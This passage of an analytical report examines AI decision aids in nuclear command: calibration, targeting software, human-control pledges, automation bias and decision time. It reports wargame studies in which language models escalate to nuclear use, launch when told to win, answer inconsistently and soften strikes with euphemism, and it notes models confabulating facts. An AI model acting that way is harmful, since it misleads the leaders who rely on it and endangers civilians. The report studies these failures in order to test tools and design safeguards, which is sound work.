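Each weight puts a different option first, although the forecasts are the same. Many leaders would consider all three weights far too low, since the highest treats a nuclear exchange as only 20 times as bad as a ceasefire is good. With a weight of 1,000, waiting would rank first by a wide margin. A president who sees only a ranked list with the limited nuclear strike at the top can't tell that a programmer chose a weight of 10. Showing the two forecasts separately would leave the choice of weight to the president.

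Forecasts can mislead by looking more exact than they are. Peters illustrates what a model might produce if the United States destroyed a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. His hypothetical figures are a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance that China does nothing, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam, and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. If a real tool displayed these figures, "68%" would suggest that the estimate was precise enough to distinguish from 60%, and "2%" might reassure a planner who would have hesitated if told that the chance was somewhere between almost nothing and one in ten.

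A language model can also support its advice with confabulations, false statements that it presents as facts. It might recommend waiting because a second radar has found nothing, when that radar is switched off. Linking each statement to a source would expose an invented report. But it helps less when the model has misread a real report, and a claim such as "Beijing will regard this as limited" may have no source at all.

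A fluent explanation does not prove how the model reached its answer. If the explanation contains an error, staff should correct it and run the question again. If the recommendation stays the same even though the correction removed its main reason, that reason probably didn't matter much.

### Checking what "92%" means

A tool is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When it states 92% confidence, it should be right about 92 times in 100. To check this, testers collect cases with known answers, group them by the tool's stated confidence and count how many it got right in each group. The table shows an invented test on 600 past detections.

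| Tool's confidence that the object was a missile | Detections | Actual missiles | Share that were missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 200 | 108 | 54% |
| 75% | 200 | 146 | 73% |
| 92% | 200 | 150 | 75% |

The first two rows are roughly right, but the last is not. With good calibration, about 184 of its 200 detections would have been missiles. For now, an officer who sees 92% should read it as about 75%. The developers could adjust the scores, but they would need to test the tool on new detections, because the adjustment is bound to look good on the data they used to make it.

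Small samples make this kind of error easy to miss. If the testers had only ten detections marked 92%, a tool that was right 75% of the time would get nine or ten right in about one test out of four. A well-calibrated tool can also be useless. About 67% of the detections in the table were missiles, so a tool that displayed 67% every time would be almost perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone distinguish missiles from other detections.

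Testers can check missile labels in this way, but they can't check a warning such as "nuclear attack, 92%" because there are no real attacks to count. They can find some false alarms by running the tool on records of past launches, since any such warning would be wrong. But to learn whether the warning would be right 92 times in 100, they would need dozens of real attacks.

Conventional wars offer a partial substitute. American satellites detected Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, for example, and their recordings can help to test whether a tool recognises a plume or predicts a missile's path. But everyone already knew that the war was under way, so the recordings are little help in deciding how to interpret a single launch during a tense peace.

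Forecasts of an opponent's reaction are even harder to check. If the United States bombed Hainan and China did nothing, that would not show whether 20% had been a good estimate of the chance that China would respond. A few more crises would not be enough to tell either. Even if a 2% forecast were exactly right, there would be about a 13% chance that the event would not occur in 100 similar crises.

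Researchers could test a model on smaller events, such as whether a rival will recall its ambassador or move ships within a week. Several hundred such forecasts might show that the model is usually overconfident, but not that its estimates remain sound when a leader fears losing his nuclear forces. Human advisers have no record of nuclear wars to learn from either. Peters argues that it would be irresponsible not to use models if they can predict enemy reactions better than people can, but nobody can directly test whether they can do so for nuclear decisions.

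A display could at least show how much the estimate depends on its assumptions, as Davis suggests, and whether it changes when staff repeat the question. If changing one guess about a Chinese leader raises the estimated chance of nuclear retaliation from 2% to 15%, the president should see both numbers and the guess.

### Adaptive targeting

Adaptive targeting means revising the choice and priority of targets during a conflict. Planners have always done some of this, but software could do it continuously. Saltini and colleagues describe a possible system that would combine satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence with a database of potential targets. An analysis program would then rank the targets by the threat they pose, their strategic importance and their current position.

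AI might also work out the technical details of a strike. Commanders would see the target list with the data behind each target's priority, and would have to approve any change before anyone acted on it. After a strike, sensor data on the damage would feed back into the analysis. This account is partly inference and doesn't show that the United States has an AI system doing all of this for nuclear weapons.

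AI Frontiers doubts that militaries need such a system for nuclear war. It argues that nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have mostly chosen in advance, so the targets are easy to find. This argument holds up well for missile silos and airfields, but it is much weaker for missiles on trucks, which a country moves so that an enemy can't find them.

Adaptive targeting is a hard case because it combines every kind of output in the table of outputs. The software labels an object as a launcher, rates its threat, adds it to the possible targets and moves it up the list. The officer then sees "priority 1", a single number that combines several uncertain judgements. An error in the label can move a target up the list just as a real change in the threat can.

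The scoring may also favour the wrong targets. A program that ranks targets by threat will tend to put a rival's nuclear launchers and command posts near the top. But destroying them could convince the rival that a full disarming attack had begun and that it must use its remaining missiles before they were destroyed too. Destroying the command posts could also kill the people who might agree to a ceasefire. A commander who wants to end the war may need to leave some of the highest-scoring targets alone.

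Feedback can make this worse. A satellite can confirm that a strike destroyed a launcher much more easily than it can show whether the strike brought peace closer. If the software learns from what the satellite can measure, it will get better at recommending strikes that destroy launchers, whatever their political effect. *AI In The Line Of Fire*, an article on tactical nuclear targeting, warns that simply moving conventional decision-support agents into nuclear command would create unacceptable risk. Conventional commanders can strike, look at the result and try again, but a nuclear strike may change the political situation too much for another attempt to put things right.

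It can also be unclear what the leader has approved. Suppose a president approves a strike on a launcher in open country at 10:00, and at 10:20 the software detects that the launcher has moved next to a town. Automatically updating the coordinates could raise the expected deaths from hundreds to tens of thousands. An examiner should find out which changes cancel the approval and whether the new target list clearly shows what has changed. Some people would go further and ban AI from choosing nuclear targets altogether.

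### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had language models play wargames among invented countries. Most of the models escalated, and a few games ended in nuclear use. Newer studies have used more capable models and, in some cases, much larger samples.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a Cold War-style crisis. News reports often call the paper "the King's College study" because Payne teaches at King's College London. The models played 21 games across seven scenarios, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced its own intention and then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

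At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. AI Frontiers misdescribes this widely quoted figure, which is a share of games rather than decisions, when it reports that the models reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time". Claude used at least a tactical nuclear weapon in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

Full strategic nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation replaced its choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident. None of the models chose any of the eight listed actions that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. Listing a peaceful option is therefore not enough if something else in the tool makes it unattractive.

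GPT-5.2's behaviour varied the most between scenarios. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Before one of its most extreme moves, it described multiple tactical nuclear strikes as "a controlled but decisive matching move". An adviser could repeat that phrase in a briefing without anyone noticing how much it understates the severity of the strikes.

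Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used separate multiple-choice questions instead of a game. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team then changed the country in charge and added sentences to some scenarios, which produced 9,514 questions. Eight models answered each question five times, for about 380,000 responses.

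In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. They chose a nuclear attack in fewer than 2% of responses. Nuclear threats were more common. Together, the two nuclear options ranged from 8% of responses for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models, compared with the 40% expected from random answers.

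The models' answers varied between runs. All five responses to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this for 42% of them. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of responses to questions where North Korea was in charge, and about 10% where the United States was. Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference is not necessarily a bias, since nuclear states have different strategies.

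A third experiment, reported by Touchent (2026) in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found models more willing to launch but also found some notable restraint. Touchent asked nine models to advise one side in the last round of a fictional contest. Only that side had nuclear weapons, its opponent could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. Touchent ran each of three scenarios, with the model's side losing, level or far ahead, 30 times in each of four languages.

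GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in every English run, even when they were far ahead. In English runs, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when it was level or ahead, but it launched in 90% of runs when it was losing. It held back when level or ahead even though the instructions were to win and did not mention civilians or morality.

The language of the question greatly changed some results. Claude Sonnet 4.6, when far ahead, launched in 40% of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Gemini Pro 3.1's launch rate was 53% in English, 13% in Japanese, and 100% in both French and Portuguese. When Touchent added an instruction to the English question to do all analysis in English, Claude Sonnet's launch rate rose from 40% to 93%. With an instruction to do the analysis in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%.

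| Experiment | Models | Task | Size | Main nuclear result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | 3 | Lead a nuclear power through a crisis | 21 games, 329 turns | Nuclear use in 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | Choose one of five responses in an escalation scenario | 76 escalation scenarios, among 151 in all | Nuclear use in under 2% of responses |
| Touchent | 9 | Advise on the last move of a game | 30 runs for each model, scenario and language | Launch rates from 0% to 100% |

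None of the three compared the models with people. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the result, models can be more aggressive than the experts. The simulation had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether human advisers would have been more restrained than the models in Payne's crises.

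### How much the experiments prove

The gap between 95% and 2% is a reason to distrust any single rate of nuclear use. The two figures count different things, and the tasks also pushed the models in different directions. In Payne's game, the side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, a side that made a concession normally lost it, and a large enough lead won the game. In one scenario, a model that used nuclear weapons was more or less following its instructions, which stated that "Success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations."

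Payne anticipates part of this objection. He concludes that the historical setting did not dictate the results, because the models behaved very differently with the same instructions and each played both sides. His best evidence is a game in which GPT-5.2 played against itself. Neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although the instructions treated backing down as a disaster for its alliances.

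This shows that the models differ, but not how much they would escalate under neutral instructions. Every scenario penalised weakness, and none rewarded a concession. Payne also acknowledges that the games with deadlines had different stories from those without, so he can't fully isolate the deadline's effect. Touchent's experiment also favoured escalation, because launching was always the winning move.

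Jensen and colleagues measured the effect of wording more directly. In some escalation scenarios, they added that the country's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. DeepSeek's rate of nuclear threats and attacks rose by 8.3 percentage points, GPT's by 4.2 and GLM's by 4.1. The other five models showed no significant change.

The tools could still be unsafe even if the instructions explained most of the results. An officer in a real crisis would probably mention a deadline, a threat to the country's survival and the danger of looking weak, because all three might be true. If such phrases change the advice, examiners have to test the instructions along with the model, using several neutral and urgent versions in every language the staff might use.

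AI Frontiers objects instead that no government would use a model this way. It argues that political leaders trust their own judgement and would neither hand over the most important decision of their lives nor blindly follow a machine's advice against their own views. It adds that a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none about nuclear decisions.

That is a good argument against treating Payne's games as a forecast of how a nuclear war would start, but a much weaker argument that the advice wouldn't matter. A leader can reject the tool's first choice and still pick from its incomplete list, or rely on an aide who used a model to assess the enemy. Neither would break the promises of human control that seven of the nine nuclear states have made in some form, according to Jensen and colleagues. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of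 Terror* reports that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI into nuclear command systems to process information faster, though the public evidence for this is thin.

The instability is therefore the finding most relevant to an examiner. It appeared in hundreds of thousands of ordinary multiple-choice answers and doesn't depend on anyone letting a model command an army. Jensen and colleagues deliberately left some randomness in the models' answers, as is normal in everyday use, and shuffled the options each time. A developer could make the advice more consistent by reducing the randomness, but more consistent advice is not necessarily better. Gemini, for example, gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also chose nuclear attacks most often.

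Newer models may behave differently. An organisation can also change a model's behaviour by adding its own instructions, documents and software, so Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete system people will use.

### What a good adviser could add

Peters wants the Pentagon to use AI to study how a war might escalate and how an enemy might react. People would still choose the targets and the course of action. His model would include profiles of Chinese leaders, their likely objectives, the forces on each side and how much each side cared about the outcome. Commanders would treat the results as one input among several.

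A planning team that has worked on one plan for months may stop noticing its weaknesses. A model can quickly generate twenty ways an opponent might respond, including some the team considered too unlikely or embarrassing to discuss. It can also generate options for the team's own side, such as a delay, a private warning or a smaller conventional attack. People can judge many of these ideas on their merits without trusting the model's probabilities.

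In one of Payne's games, for example, Claude was close to victory and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve. With the deadline near, GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. The game can't show how likely this is in real life, but a planner could ask whether a plan relies on a cornered enemy staying as cautious as before. Payne sees simulations as a powerful way to explore such questions, provided researchers check where the models reason differently from people.

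A model of an enemy leader could still give planners false confidence, because its profile may be wrong and it may repeat what a government says in public. In a small sample that Jensen and colleagues reviewed, a quarter of the responses written for China mentioned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. That promise is relevant, but a planner also needs to consider what China would do if its leaders were about to lose their nuclear forces.

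In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials discuss whether better decision support would reduce nuclear risk or merely make escalation faster. The answer depends largely on when people use it. Before a crisis, planners can spend a week debating a surprising suggestion, consulting regional specialists and running the model again. They can then add any good options, including peaceful ones, to the plans that the president's advisers keep ready. If the same suggestion first appears ten minutes before a possible impact, nobody has time to check whether it is sound.

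## Human control: automation bias and time to decide

People are usually expected to reject bad advice from a machine. Most nuclear states have promised to keep a human in control, and these promises are the closest thing to an international rule on AI in nuclear command. Some promises cover more of the work leading up to a decision than others, and they leave open how the human would notice that a tool was wrong.

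### What states have promised

In the summer of 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a joint paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. That October, the American Nuclear Posture Review made the same commitment for the president's decisions and added that a human would be "in the loop". This is the only such commitment in Pentagon policy, according to Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024). The Pentagon's directive on conventional autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop when troops use force, as the officials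 who revised it explained in War on the Rocks.

Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower statement in November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", but did not mention the work that informs the decision.

Russia and the United States both returned to the subject of human control in their reports to the 2026 review conference. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* sets the national statements side by side. Russia reported that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs, under strict oversight by its top leaders. Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026) adds that the report names the president as the decision-maker and is apparently the first Russian statement of its kind. Kimball dates the report to May, but Strategic Simplicity discussed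 it before the conference opened on 27 April.

In its report, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions". This settled whether the 2022 wording still applied. In March 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, had told senators that he planned no new posture review because the 2018 one was good enough, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*.

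| Text | Informing the decision | Making it | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, British and American paper, 2022 | Yes, for "critical" actions | Assumed | Yes, for "critical" actions |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Russian report, 2026 | Not mentioned separately | Yes | Not mentioned separately |
| American report, 2026 | Yes | Assumed | Yes |

The difference matters in cases like the machine summary that left out an annual exercise and made a rival's launchers look threatening. A president who ordered a strike because of that summary would still have complied with the Biden–Xi statement, since a human made the decision. Under the 2022 paper, somebody would have to explain which human had controlled the summary, though the three governments could still reply that the summary wasn't "critical".

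The American report of 2026 drops the words "all actions critical to" from the promise of human control. This could widen the promise to everything that informs the president, or it could mean that one human somewhere in the process is enough. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) notes that a White House rule keeps the older wording. The rule bars agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to informing or executing the president's decision. Congress, by contrast, wrote only about "positive human actions in execution" of that decision.

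The other promises mostly concern the decision or the weapons. Britain has pledged to maintain "human political control", China wants humans to take "ultimate responsibility", and India says nuclear decisions will remain under human control. Pakistan supports the principle and urges every nuclear state to endorse it.

### What "in the loop" means

The phrase "human in the loop" comes from rules for conventional weapons. Under a Pentagon definition from 2012, a human is in the loop if a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise each target. A human "on the loop" can stop the weapon but doesn't have to approve its actions. A weapon with no human in or on the loop is fully automated.

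This definition works well enough for launching a missile but not for a briefing, because there is no target to authorise when software merges a satellite reading with a radar track. A government could call it human control whether a person approved every merged track, looked at a sample, or was simply in the room.

The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) draws a more demanding meaning of human control from past practice. People in the nuclear command system have had to "verify and analyze the information" it provides, deal with technical faults and make the launch decision. Someone who only says yes or no does just the last of these jobs.

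States have not agreed on what human control means. In December 2024, Russia told the United Nations that it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear definition in law. That is accurate, though the objection also suits a government that dislikes outside limits. Saltini and Pan add that even if every nuclear state promised human control, there would be no simple way to verify those promises.

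In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026), Christopher Ford, a former senior American arms-control official, argues that the Biden–Xi statement was easy to make because leaders are unlikely to want a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons anyway. He expects AI to be used to advise on nuclear decisions, which the statement doesn't cover.

### The argument that a human is enough

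A defender of decision aids could argue that a faulty tool can waste time but cannot start a war, as long as a person makes the decision. On this view, the tool cannot launch anything, so the worst it can do is give bad advice, which the person can refuse.

The argument depends on the leader having the authority to reject the output, information that shows it may be wrong, enough time to use that information, and enough independence to trust it over the machine. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop: Battlefield Maps for Drone Autonomy*, an article from the Lieber Institute at West Point, argues that drone operators similarly need a communications link, spare time and spare attention, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three.

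Authority is the best-supported premise, at least at the top of the chain of command, because no adviser or machine can force an American president to launch. *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (2021), a legal article that proposes a statute to limit the president's power over nuclear weapons, calls that power "all but complete".

People lower in the chain of command may doubt an output but be unable to stop the actions it triggers, as when a command aircraft took off needlessly in June 1980. The analysts who know a tool's weaknesses may not be included in the conference call. An examiner should ask who can delay the output at each stage, and whether that person has ever done so in an exercise.

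It is less safe to assume that a president will have the information needed to reject a false report. A president has no reason to reject one if every screen and adviser repeats it. The officers who dismissed the false attack warning of 1979 could do so because they received data directly from the sensors.

More capable tools can remove this kind of check without anyone deciding to do so. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* describes how AI systems take over filtering information and arranging choices before a person gets involved. People keep formal authority but become supervisors. Ford says that being "on the loop" helps only if the supervisor can tell what is happening in it.

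### Whether people reject wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. It can lead people to act on a wrong output, or to not act because the machine raised no alarm. Until recently there was very little experimental evidence on how strongly it affects soldiers.

In 2022, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They published the results in 2024. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject it, while people with a little knowledge were the most inclined to over-trust it. The tendency to over-trust levelled off among those who knew more. Their explanation resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

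In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment*, 2026). They invited 529 cadets on a compulsory course, and 236 completed the experiment. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

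The main comparison used the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of rounds counted | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Classed as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of rounds counted | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | 44.4% (229 of 516) |

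The third row is the most useful for an examiner because it covers only wrong advice. It also adjusts for age, sex, skill at the task, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The cadets were clearly less prone to this error than the public, since the uncertainty ranges (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public) don't overlap.

The reason is less clear. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this training may explain the result, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. Participants' knowledge of AI did not predict the error once the analysis separated cadets from the public. West Point may instead attract or select people who stick to their answers. The two surveys also took place three years apart, one before ChatGPT's release and one after.

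Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the young public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of well-placed trust. But the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets gained nothing by responding to it. In a real command post, a tool with an undeserved certificate might mislead such officers more than it would mislead anyone else.

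A reliable tool can also make its users less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Staff are therefore most likely to accept a serious mistake from a warning filter when it is the filter's first in ten years of use.

### Algorithm aversion

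The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output even when it is better than one's own judgment. Kahn and colleagues found that both groups did this at about the same rate. They concluded that whatever protects cadets from over-trust does not make them more willing to accept good advice.

Their numbers only weakly support that conclusion. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 519, which is almost exactly the 516 in their count. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580 rounds, and their count is 1,592. The counts therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, in many of the supposed rejections people kept an answer that the AI had confirmed, and the 44%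 doesn't show how often anyone refused good advice. The result on over-trust is more reliable, because anyone who switched to a wrong answer must have started with the right one.

One of the two errors can still fall while the other rises. In an invented example, an officer receives 100 pieces of advice that contradict her first view, and half of them are right. She rejects 10 of the 50 right ones and accepts 20 of the 50 wrong ones, which makes 30 mistakes. After a course on the failures of AI, she rejects 30 right ones and accepts 10 wrong ones. Her automation bias has halved, but she now makes 40 mistakes. Like a higher alarm threshold, general suspicion reduces one error and increases the other. To reduce both, she needs a way to tell good advice from bad, such as checking the original image.

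Aversion is also dangerous in nuclear command. If a tool correctly identifies a flash as sunlight on a cloud, an officer who doesn't believe it will pass the false alarm up the chain of command. Saltini and Pan also point to the opposite danger, that operators who distrust a system will hesitate when they need to act quickly.

Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes, the cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner, as a real case of aversion to automation. They write that the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected this identification. The Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim, that the system's data, including a civilian transponder code, were correct and the crew departed from them. Distrust of the machine was only one possible reason, along with stress, confusion and the expectation of an attack.

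### The Patriot shootdowns

The American Patriot air-defence system is a real-world example of over-trust in automation. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew fired and killed both airmen. On 2 April the system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 jet as a ballistic missile, and a Patriot missile killed the F/A-18's pilot.

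The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognising general kinds of threat and given too little attention to false alarms. The battery also lacked the communications links that would have given it a wider picture of nearby aircraft, and the Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the US Army had trained crews to trust the software.

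The Board also compared nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles with about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engaged. With missiles so rare compared with friendly flights, even a good classifier's "missile" label deserved suspicion, but the crews had little time and few means to check it.

The Tornado's crew died although the battery had a human in the loop. The operators had the authority to hold fire, but they had too little information and time, and their training had made them less independent. They were also protecting themselves and others from an attack they had good reason to expect. Kahn and colleagues would distinguish this from ordinary automation bias. If an organisation tells its staff to trust a tool more than its accuracy justifies, the fault lies with the procedure, and testing individual officers for bias would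 not reveal it.

The evidence from more recent wars is less clear. Ford repeats claims that Israeli officers approved targets from the AI tool Lavender as though a human had already decided on them, but says he can't judge whether the claims are true. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that officers had only seconds for each target were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. Either way, an examiner would have to read the commanders' rules as well as watch the operators.

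### Cadets and presidents

The cadets were about 23 years old and had just practised the task. They could check the AI's advice by looking at the picture, and mistakes had no consequences for them. A president would probably be more than twice their age, might never have rehearsed the decision, and could not check the AI's advice by sight, because a missile would not be visible from the White House. A president's training for the task may be closer to the general public's than to the cadets'.

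The experiment applies better to duty officers, who, like the cadets, are trained to judge signals against known features and do so repeatedly. Kahn and colleagues still want further tests on sergeants, mid-career officers and other branches of the armed forces. Nuclear warning officers also work in teams, and a test of individuals cannot show whether colleagues correct one another or all defer to the same screen.

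A president's advisers might catch an error that the president missed. They might also make the error more convincing if they have all read the same machine summary and all sound sure. Nobody has published an experiment that tests a head of government and real advisers with a faulty nuclear decision aid, so the assumption that the leader would judge independently remains untested.

### A time budget

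The remaining premise is that the leader has enough time. Three figures give a rough starting point for estimating the time available for launch on warning. An intercontinental missile flies for 30 minutes, satellites were expected to give 27 minutes of warning, and officers needed six minutes to dismiss the false attack of 1979. Hillary Clinton, a former secretary of state, said in a 2016 presidential debate that about four minutes pass between the president's order and the launch.

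The flight time of a submarine's missile depends on the submarine's distance from its target. An object launched at 45 degrees that lands 1,000 kilometres away is in the air for about seven and a half minutes (√(2 × distance ÷ gravity)). The powered climb adds a little, so the table uses eight minutes. The table also assumes the satellites take three minutes to report the launch in both cases.

| Minutes left before impact | Missile from a distant silo | Missile from a submarine 1,000 km away |
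|---|---|---|
| At launch | 30 | 8 |
| When satellites report it | 27 | 5 |
| After a six-minute conference | 21 | None |
| After reserving four minutes to carry out an order | 17 | None |

Aides must reach and brief the president during the 17 minutes, which leaves less time to decide. Waiting for radar would shorten the time further. Radar gives 15 minutes of warning, which would leave 11 after the reserve, even if nobody needed to discuss what it showed. President Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

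If the missile came from a submarine, the warhead would arrive while the conference was still in session. Even if the satellites reported after one minute instead of three, only one minute would remain after the conference, which is less than the order needs. A considered human decision before impact is unrealistic in this case, with or without AI. Such a missile could reach Washington but not silos far inland, so it mainly threatens the leader and the command posts.

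These deadlines apply only to a state that wants to launch before the incoming warheads explode, so how much time it has to decide depends at least as much on its forces and plans as on its software.

### Whether saved minutes give leaders longer to think

Ford makes one of the better arguments for AI in a short crisis. He believes that a president facing an attack warning has a limited set of prepared strikes and only "a handful of minutes". A president who wanted to spare some targets, or to know how many civilians a different plan would kill, might get no useful answer in that time. An AI tool could work out the alternative and estimate its effects. Ford accepts that the result might be worse than what experienced advisers could produce given hours, which the president won't have.

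It is fair to compare the tool with what a president has now, but Ford admits that very little is public about the present system, so outsiders can't measure the improvement. A strike plan that software generates in two minutes also brings a new problem, because nobody has reviewed it the way planners review a prepared one. The tool might let the president exercise more moral judgement, but on the basis of a wrong estimate.

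Others reply that faster tools will not give people more time to decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* asks what human control would mean if AI sped up decisions so much that people had to rely on it to keep up. Kimball fears that speed will weaken oversight of both the plans and the final decision.

Conventional targeting gives this reply some support. Ford cites a report that an operator of the Pentagon's Maven system could approve up to 80 targets in an hour, compared with 30 without it, which cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. The army used the time saved to approve more targets, and one account describes operators repeating "Accept. Accept. Accept." The time saved can also be used to cut staff, which leaves fewer people who might notice a mistake. Kahn and colleagues report that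 an American corps using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000.

The comparison with nuclear warning is imperfect because the attacker determines how many launches there are to assess, so a faster warning centre can't use the time it saves to assess more. But commanders could start to promise the president an answer sooner, or planners could add more options for the president to consider on the same call. A rival that expected a faster response might also speed up its own. Any of these could plausibly use up the time saved, but no public record from nuclear exercises shows whether this happens.

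The time budget also limits what faster analysis can achieve. If a tool cut the conference from six minutes to two, the president would have 21 minutes instead of 17 after a launch from the distant silo. After a submarine launch, three minutes would remain once the conference ended, too few to carry out an order. The tool would help most where the president already had the most time. It also could not speed up radar detection, because a radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon.

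A state could settle part of the dispute by timing its own exercises. Suppose the assessment reaches the person playing the president four minutes earlier than before. If the decision also comes four minutes earlier, the organisation is acting faster but the leader has no more time to decide. If the decision comes at the same time as before, the leader has gained four minutes, and the exercise record should show whether anybody used them to check the evidence.

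### Making control real

Providence argues that planners should define the human's task before deciding where a machine can help. In a nuclear conference, that task includes rejecting bad outputs, so staff have to practise doing it. In an exercise, trainers could mix correct machine assessments with false ones that are fluent and confident, without telling anyone which are which. They should count both false outputs accepted and correct ones rejected, since a team could avoid accepting any false output by ignoring the tool.

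Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommends examinations and formal qualifications for people who use such tools in lethal operations. It also recommends that military units renew their certification regularly and record both the software's flaws and users' mistakes. These measures would suit warning crews but would be harder to apply to a president, who can't be removed from office for failing an examination. A president's staff could at least include false outputs in briefings and rehearsals.

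People also need to see raw evidence that hasn't passed through the tool. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of research on automation bias, which found that the most effective designs make users verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. A satellite image and a separate radar report may therefore help users more than the tool's explanation of its own output.

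The Arms Control Association proposes separating early-warning systems from the systems that authorise nuclear use, so that a person has to carry information from one to the other. This would stop a software error from passing automatically between them, but it would add little human judgement if the person only retyped what the early-warning system displayed.

One officer at the conference should have the job of arguing against the machine's assessment. That officer would need the raw data, a guaranteed turn to speak before the recommendation, and protection from punishment if the attack proved real. The most useful task might be to find the best innocent explanation for the evidence and say what observation would confirm it. Petrov did something like this on his own in 1983. But if the role is formal, colleagues can discount the objections because they know someone has to make them. In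 experiments, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth found that people who sincerely disagree stimulate more original thinking than those who play devil's advocate. Rotating the job among officers, and choosing someone who already has doubts if anyone does, would reduce the problem.

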